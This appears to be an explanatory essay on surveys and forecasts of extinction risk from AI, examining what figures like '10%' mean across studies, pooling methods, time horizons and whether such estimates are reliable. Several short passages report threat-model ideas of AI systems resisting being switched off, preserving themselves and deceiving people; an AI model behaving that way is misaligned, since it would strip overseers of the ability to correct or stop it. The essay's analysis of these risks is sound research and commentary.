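The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey that produced the 10% median. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of its respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46% said this about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

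Still, the two results are in some tension. A 10% chance that eight billion people die amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation, so a researcher who took her own 10% at face value would probably rank extinction first. Many researchers may have a distant century in mind, since the general question has no time limit, or a form of disempowerment that they would find bearable. They may also not hold the number very firmly. The 3% doesn't refute the 10%, but it suggests that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, though a reader of the headlines might easily assume they are.

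### Other groups, similar questions

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their answers were much higher than those of AI Impacts' respondents, who had no time limit, even though a deadline should lower the estimates.

The obvious reason for the group's high median is that people who put the risk at one in a thousand rarely build a career on preventing it, so few of them are in the group to lower it. Some of the 59 respondents commented that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survive, so a high answer doesn't always mean that the person expects a disaster.

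AI researchers in general are also self-selected, so there may be no neutral group of experts to ask. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that career choice could make AI researchers' estimates too low, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably destroy humanity may not want to help build it.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, gave the talk. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. The main question was the general one from AI Impacts, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was already in the 40% to 60% band before the event and rose to the 60% to 80% band afterwards.

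People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical, and the added assumption probably raised their estimates further. The answer format may also have raised them. AI Impacts let people write any number, whereas the Harvard audience chose from seven bands. A person with no firm opinion may well pick the middle band, which was 40% to 60%. The AI researchers' 2023 median of 5% would have fallen in the second-lowest band.

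In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's summary of the results, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said far too little is known to give an estimate.

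| Group | Deadline | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | None, or 100 years | 1,489 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | 2100 | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | None | 89 | Between 40% and 60% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | 2050 | 50 | Not given |

A median can include only people who give a number, so it would describe the other two groups and leave out the Nordic group that refused to estimate, along with anyone else who thinks the question has no answer yet.

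### Familiarity with AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether AI experts who know the arguments for AI risk are more worried than those who don't. If they are, that might be a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously. His sample was 111 experts, about 10% of the people he e-mailed, most of whom were authors at the NeurIPS conference.

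Field asked the experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The experts then rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They did not give probabilities for any of the statements, so the ratings measure their attitudes to risk rather than their estimates of it.

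Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was –0.23, which means that familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

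Field concludes that much of the skepticism may come from not knowing the literature. Someone who doubts that shutting down an AI would be difficult may not have heard the argument that a capable system could have reasons to prevent it, and might change their mind after hearing it.

The numbers are equally consistent with worry leading people to learn the terms. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly won't read about it. Similarly, people who know the technical terms of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. About 9% of Field's respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship program that also funded his study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, so they could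 account for a good part of the correlation.

In his study, Field randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, and he couldn't distinguish the change from chance. This suggests that learning the arguments doesn't raise concern substantially, but the test was weak because people read for only a few minutes and only 87 reached this part of the study.

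The Harvard event had a larger effect on newcomers than on experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. In the estimates given before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high they put the risk.

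In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought less, so any link between the two seems small. Reading about the subject may make researchers more worried, or worried researchers may read more about it. To tell which, someone would have to follow the same researchers for years and record whether the reading or the worry came first.

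### The odds of being struck by lightning

People rarely have to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, and when a survey asks for a percentage, they may think only of whole numbers. Someone who means "very unlikely" might then write 5%. In a 2023 test, which Grace describes in her replies for AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a group of respondents the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X".

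The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual wording. If the usual answer were 5%, dividing it by a full million would give 1 in 20 million. The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities had a much smaller effect in 2023, when it doubled the expected wait for HLMI.

Grace doubts that this finding undermines her results. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and they can't all have meant a tiny chance. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the finding, and it may not hold for people with more mathematical training.

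These are good arguments if respondents already have a definite probability in mind when they see the question. If they don't, they may form one on the spot, and the examples and answer format could largely determine it. Grace also argues that if the low answers came from more careful thought, people who had thought more about AI would give lower estimates, and they don't. But those people may have thought about AI because it worried them, so this comparison has the same weakness as Field's.

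The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Seeing a list of very rare events may lead people to assume that extinction is similarly rare, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may lead them to give a higher figure. The test also changed both the examples and the answer format. Researchers could separate the effects by giving one group the "1 in X" format without examples, and another group the same format with examples of more common misfortunes, such as a house fire or a broken leg.

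## What "ten percent" can mean

The figure 10% keeps appearing in surveys about AI, but what it measures varies. Most of the examples below come from surveys already described. The last comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts estimated how much harm AI will do within five years.

| What the 10% measures | Example |
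|---|---|
| The middle respondent's credence | AI Impacts' 2024 median for extinction or severe disempowerment |
| A threshold | 51% of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance |
| A share of people | About 10% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans |
| The chance of a capability by a given year | AI Impacts' 2023 forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 |
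| A share of the world's population | LEAP's global catastrophe, which kills more than a tenth of humanity |
| The chance of a defined harm within five years | Saeri and colleagues' estimates for 18 of 24 AI risks, each at least 10% |

A median and a threshold can describe the same answers. If the median is 10%, at least half of the respondents answered 10% or more. But the share of respondents at or above a threshold can be any size, and reporting it often sounds more alarming than reporting the median. In 2023 the median for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI was 5%, while 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes the 38% and correctly adds that the question assumed AI better than humans at all tasks. A reader who remembers only "38%" and "human extinction" may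 mistake the share of respondents for the probability of extinction.

The same mistake can happen with "one in ten". Suppose ten out of a hundred researchers are certain that AI will destroy humanity and the other ninety rule it out. The mean probability is 10%, although none of them thinks the chance is 10%.

Some forecasts contain two percentages of different kinds. LEAP's 10%, for example, is the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. In its survey on timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The 80% is the model's required success rate, and the 50% is the median expert's estimate of the chance that a model will reach that rate by 2030.

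Figures for p(doom) are often the least definite, because people use the term for different events. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write that it typically means human extinction within the 21st century. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). The treaty proposal quotes Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The phrase gives no date and could cover a disaster from which people recover within fifty years.

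### A catastrophe within five years

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy.

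The experts rated each risk twice, under different assumptions about safeguards. In the business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic safeguards |
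|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimate of at least 10%, and new safeguards reduced the number above 10% to five. One of the five was inequality and unemployment, the risk closest to economic obsolescence, at 11%. But a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, can count as a catastrophe here, and most people could still have jobs after a loss of that size.

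The financial threshold is low for something called catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though much of that crime doesn't depend on AI.

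The experts estimated the chance of each catastrophe separately. They did not estimate the chance that at least one will happen, and it can't be calculated from their answers alone. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 could only happen together, it would be 10%. The risks certainly overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a use of AI for weapons. The Indian broadcaster NDTV nevertheless reported a single "10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm.

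The percentages are also means, so a few very worried experts can raise them. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

LEAP's experts gave only a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid, but LEAP defined a catastrophe as killing about 800 million people. The definitions may not explain the whole difference, though. LEAP's median answers imply a chance of about 15% that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance of harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher. Some of them may have had harm to democracy in mind, which LEAP's question leaves out. Saeri and colleagues also concede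 that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually concerned about them.

### Ten answers and their summaries

Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 76 percent. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.2%, because the answers add up to 162. Four of the ten people give at least a 10% chance.

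The answers are invented, but they have the same median and mean as the answers to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. If the two people who answered 5% had answered 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only one percentage point.

Surveys of the public show even larger differences. The forum post *public opinion about existential risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on the chance of human extinction within 50 years. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, and the means from 11% to 18%. Between 11% and 18% of participants put the chance at 50% or more, so a minority accounted for most of the mean.

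The most common answer can be misleading too. Rethink Priorities (2024) summarizes earlier work in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Their most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Evidently many people gave the same very low number, while the higher answers were spread out.

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean. Another is to take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n answers. For example, the geometric mean of 1% and 4% is 2%.

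A plain geometric mean of probabilities doesn't quite work, as the post *aggregating forecasts* shows. If two forecasters give an 80% and a 99% chance of rain, the geometric mean is 89.0%. For no rain, they give 20% and 1%, with a geometric mean of 4.5%. The two results add up to only 93.5%. The remedy, which Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, set out in general form, is to divide by the sum:

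pooled probability = G / (G + H)

G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event happens, and H is the geometric mean of the probabilities that it doesn't. For rain, this gives 89.0 / 93.5, or about 95.2%. With only two outcomes, the result is the same as the geometric mean of the odds, which Adamczewski considered for the survey dates.

A single answer of zero therefore makes the pooled probability zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the veto effect. If somebody else answers 100%, H is zero as well and the formula gives no result at all. In the example with ten people, a great deal therefore depends on how an analyst treats the person who answered 0%:

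| Treatment of the 0% answer | Median | Mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as exactly zero | 5% | 16.2% | 0% |
| Replace it with one in a million | 5% | 16.2% | 3.1% |
| Replace it with one in a thousand | 5% | 16.2% | 6.0% |
| Leave it out | 5% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, seven of 163 participants put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, left them out because he thinks nobody can be infinitely confident. He supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low. Among the others, the mean risk was 0.120% a year and the geometric mean was 0.0055%, about 22 times lower. Leaving out the zeros makes both figures somewhat too high, because it removes the least worried forecasters.

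The geometric pool has an advantage over the mean when people have different evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither sees it. Together they know that it is almost certainly under the third, but the mean of their probabilities for that bed is only about 50%. The geometric pool gives 94.6%, because it assigns a low probability to any bed that either expert has nearly ruled out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also reports that this kind of pooling has typically beaten the mean on real forecasts.

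*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the mean when someone has two experts' answers and doesn't know which expert to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is the average of their answers. AI researchers who disagree about extinction have mostly seen the same machines and can read the same arguments, so their disagreement is probably closer to this case than to one where the experts have different evidence. That favors the mean, but it is hard to be confident about this.

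### Ten years or seventy-five

A 10% chance within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% chance within 75. To compare them, one can convert each into a yearly risk. If the total risk over n years is P, and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The formula uses the chance of survival. A 90% chance of surviving ten years requires a 98.95% chance of surviving each year, because 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9.

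| A 10% chance within | Risk per year | Chance within 75 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 79% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 55% |
| 75 years | 0.14% | 10% |

A person who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and expects the yearly risk to stay constant, should give about 55% within 75 years. If she gives only 15% within 75 years, she must expect the risk to fall sharply after the first decade.

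Few people believe the risk is constant. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe after rapid progress are 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. The median expert therefore seems to expect the decades just after a breakthrough to be the most dangerous.

AI Impacts' general question about extinction has no time limit. At any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of extinction eventually approaches 100%. A respondent who answers 10% must therefore think the yearly risk will shrink towards zero, for example because people will either lose control of AI in the period when it overtakes them or learn to keep it safe for good. The answer doesn't show how long the respondent expects that period to last.

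### If human-level AI is built

Suppose three researchers estimate the chance that somebody builds human-level AI by 2060, and the chance that it then leaves most people unable to earn a living. All the numbers are invented:

| Researcher | Human-level AI by 2060 | Displacement, if it is built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Clara | 20% | 10% | 2% |

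A journalist could truthfully quote Anna, Ben or Clara as saying 10%. Anna and Ben put the overall chance at 10%. Clara's 10% assumes that somebody builds the AI, and her overall figure is 2%.

Anna and Ben arrive at the same overall chance in different ways. Anna expects human-level AI but thinks people will probably cope with it. Ben doubts that anyone will build it but thinks there is an even chance that it would displace people if someone did. If a laboratory announced human-level AI tomorrow and they believed it, Anna's estimate would rise to 12.5% and Ben's to 50%, without either of them changing their mind about what such AI does to people.

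Growiec and Prettner mark this difference by writing p(doom|TAI) for the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives, their term for machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Quoting only the overall figure can mislead too, because Ben's 10% understates how dangerous he thinks the technology would be.

Longer chains of conditions are easy to multiply wrongly. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, the steps don't have to be independent, provided that each probability assumes all the steps before it. Suppose Ben also gives a 50% chance, if human-level AI is built, to people losing their say in politics. He can't simply multiply 20%, 50% and 50% to get a 5% chance of all three, because the last step needs the chance of political loss given that people have already lost their livelihoods. If people lose their political say in exactly the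 cases where they lose their livelihoods, that chance is 100%, and the chance of all three is 10%.

The same paper distinguishes a catastrophe from permanent disempowerment. Converting a 10% chance of catastrophe into a chance of permanent disempowerment also requires estimates of how likely people are to recover and how likely they are to lose their influence gradually without a catastrophe.

### Whether the estimate assumes a response

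Most questions about extinction don't specify whether governments and companies will do anything to prevent it. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 30% if nobody acts and 5% if countries agree on strict rules, and she thinks such an agreement is 80% likely. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, which is 10%.

One researcher might put the chance as low as 10% only because she expects ministers to agree on rules. A minister who concluded from her estimate that no agreement was necessary would have badly misunderstood it. Another researcher might also answer 10% but think that rules would make no difference, because he sees the danger as a technical problem that laboratories either will or won't solve.

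*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses survey answers to model whether rival countries would keep to an agreement on AI. One input to the model is the chance of disaster without coordination. The paper treats the surveyed probabilities as overall ones that already allow for possible coordination, so the chance without it would presumably be higher. This interpretation is reasonable, but some respondents may not have considered coordination at all.

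Saeri and colleagues avoided much of the problem by asking about two levels of safeguards. The assumption matters, since the experts' average probability for dangerous capabilities is about ten percentage points lower under the stronger safeguards. But the scenario descriptions are short, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### Why 5, 10 and 50 are such common answers

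People who have to pick a number often choose from a short list. Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of “Prominent Numbers” in open numerical judgment*, propose that they start with the powers of ten, their doubles and their halves. Between 1 and 99, these are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Even professional stock traders prefer such numbers, according to *Pick a Number, Not Just Any Number*, an article about the study from UVA McIntire. These numbers are a shortcut for people who have a rough sense of size but no specific criteria, and nearly everyone who has to estimate the chance of human extinction is in that position.

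People are especially likely to give round numbers when they estimate probabilities. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on errors in judging probability, notes that participants tend to answer in multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points. People have another reason to choose 50, because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday way of saying that one has no idea.

Statisticians call this bunching of answers heaping. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) gives the example of smokers, who tend to report how many cigarettes they smoke in multiples of 5, 10 or 20, which can bias estimates of the average. It also cites Manski and Molinari, who in 2010 treated rounded answers as partial information. On that approach, 10% stands for a range, which would run from 7.5% to 15% if researchers round to the nearest of the six prominent numbers.

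Rounding can also turn a small change in belief into a large change in the median. If the typical researcher's belief rose from 7% to 8%, the published median could double from 5% to 10%, as AI Impacts' median did between 2023 and 2024.

Asking for a percentage may discourage very low answers, as the test with the odds of being killed by lightning suggested. A commenter on the forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that people usually see percentages used for events with a chance between 5% and 95%, and odds such as "one in a million" used for rare events like winning the lottery.

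### From words to numbers and back

Some respondents probably start with a phrase such as "unlikely but not negligible" and then pick a number to fit it. Ten percent is a natural choice, because 1% can look like a dismissal and 50% like a prediction. Their answer then shows roughly how seriously they take the risk, but it isn't the result of a calculation.

Official scales and ordinary usage fit this reading of 10% only loosely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* equates "unlikely" with 30% or less. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, though their interpretations varied widely. Yet European medicine leaflets describe a side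 effect as "very common" if it affects at least one user in ten.

People also differ in what they mean by the same word. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found each person's usage fairly consistent but found that usage varied between people, so "likely" might mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Two researchers who both consider extinction "unlikely" could then write 5% and 25% without disagreeing about the danger.

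A number's meaning can change again when readers turn it back into words. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often associated "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen. This effect remained when a number followed the word, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", but disappeared when the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)". People's answers were then spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one. A journalist who describes a 10% risk of extinction as "unlikely" may therefore leave some readers thinking that researchers have ruled it out, even if the article gives the figure in the next line.

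### What a definite figure has to include

For a percentage to have a definite meaning, whoever reports it must state the event, any condition, the period, the population and the summary statistic. Three figures close to 10% look quite different once these details are filled in:

| | LEAP, 2026 | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Event | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment, such as a loss of over $100 billion | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
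| Condition | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards | None stated |
| Period | By 2100 | Five years, to 2030 | None stated |
| Population | LEAP's AI experts | Experts on AI risk who rated this one | Authors at six leading AI venues who replied |
| Summary | Median | Mean | Median |

A journalist can report everything in the LEAP column in one long sentence. AI Impacts' 10% can't be reported as fully, because the survey left each respondent to decide what period the estimate covered and how governments would respond.

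## Whether these estimates are reliable

A percentage can specify an event, period and population and still be a guess. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that every published probability of extinction from AI is a guess. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They reposted it in September 2026 with "(still)" added before "too unreliable" in the title, because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

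Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that stops a company from releasing an AI model must justify the decision to everyone who loses by it. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could help a government justify such a decision: pointing to similar cases in the past, deriving the number from a theory that works, or showing a record of good judgment on similar questions. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI, and that the estimates should therefore carry no weight in policy.

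They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they approve of forecasting in general. Narayanan even advises LEAP.

### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

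To estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, people have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these comparisons helps estimate whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it, the two questions that account for most of the uncertainty.

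A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, because the same physics applies to both. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system needs by comparing the system with the brain. Their assumptions are much less well supported than the astronomers', and the answer has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

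The argument that these experts are only guessing seems largely right, but it undermines low estimates as much as high ones. If engineers put the chance that a bridge will collapse this year at anywhere from 0.1% to 30%, and none of them had a good model of the bridge, few people would treat that uncertainty as a reason to drive across it.

The estimates for AI are even further apart. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the middle 90% of estimates from all experts and superforecasters as roughly one in a million to 37%, excluding answers of zero. Individual forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this uncertainty accounted for about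 half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, most of which concern AI progress, and that disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, says such predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless" (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times, 2026). Yet she also thinks the superforecasters, who give low estimates, are probably closer to the truth. If everyone is clueless, it is hard to see why she favours the low estimates. The wide spread is a reason to be unsure how large the risk is, which rules out being confident that it is tiny.

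Grace makes the narrower point that even poor forecasters can show that people who work in AI worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond with their example of two people who predict an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody should take seriously without evidence. That objection is fair when someone offers only a number, but the researchers who worry about AI also give reasons, and a critic can examine those without accepting anybody's percentage.

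### Telling good forecasters from bad ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other subjects is not a reason to trust her when she has neither past cases nor a theory to go on. In their example, a brilliant forecaster of elections would deserve no special trust if she announced an alien landing, because the two subjects have so little in common.

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a statistical problem. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. The other is plainly better, but showing this under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), it would take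 about a trillion from each. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

That conclusion is too strong. In the example, the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough for their answers to differ. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation for the logarithmic score puts the number of questions needed at about 100,000. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

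A simpler check is to count how many of the disasters a forecaster considers unlikely happen. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, all of which are in fact nearly impossible. If her forecasts were right, about three of the disasters should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A research group with enough questions could therefore catch people who habitually exaggerate small risks. It still couldn't tell whether someone who judges floods and epidemics well also judges machines well, so this check doesn't answer the objection about aliens.

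Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Logarithmic scoring of forecasts may also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% to something that then happens. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind is therefore safer giving a number near the top of it. But no one will ever be penalized for misjudging human extinction, so this incentive may not affect many people.

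They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out. They justify this by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for politics, but it is not evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### A claim nobody could disprove

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the forecasts aren't scientific claims. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026. She compared claims that can't be proved or disproved to religious arguments.

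A probability is hard to disprove with a single event. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day proves her wrong. Meteorologists get around this by forecasting every day, so their forecasts can be compared with how often it rains. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to do the checking.

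Waiting for a forecast's deadline to pass does little to show whether the forecast was reliable. For example, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Suppose someone in 2026 finds 10% and a skeptic's 0.1% equally believable. Humanity's survival to 2036 has a 90% chance under the 10% forecast and a 99.9% chance under the skeptic's. If humanity does survive, her confidence in the 10% forecast should therefore fall only from 50% to about 47%.

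Khlaaf's demand makes more sense when applied to the steps that lead to the outcome. In one common scenario, AI designs a pathogen. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a second doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that a design is far from a working weapon because the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. He also pointed out that instructions for chemical weapons are freely available, yet laws and controls on materials have kept the weapons rare. He wants policy to rest on a chain of physical evidence. Researchers can test parts of such a chain, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps people with laboratory work.

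Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk came up earlier, thinks the details of any one route don't matter, because an AI that could improve itself without human help would come up with methods people haven't imagined. That could be true, but it weakens the case for any particular estimate, since the failure of a known method wouldn't count as evidence against his view. To make his view testable, he would have to say what we should observe before such a system exists.

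In *The problem with P(doom)*, the journalist Tim Harford (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that tries to forecast observable events. AI systems forecast harms from AI that range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest harm at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Researchers can score the forecasts of smaller harms within a few years by checking whether those harms happened, and can do the same with LEAP's forecast of an event with at least 50 deaths.

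A good record of forecasting small AI disasters may be little help in judging forecasts of extinction, because the causes may differ. A small disaster might come from a faulty update at a power company, whereas extinction scenarios usually involve machines that resist being switched off. This could limit attempts to learn about large AI disasters from small ones, the way astronomers learn about large asteroids from small ones.

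### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament now has a partial scorecard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of them asked about AI's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what then happened:

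| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

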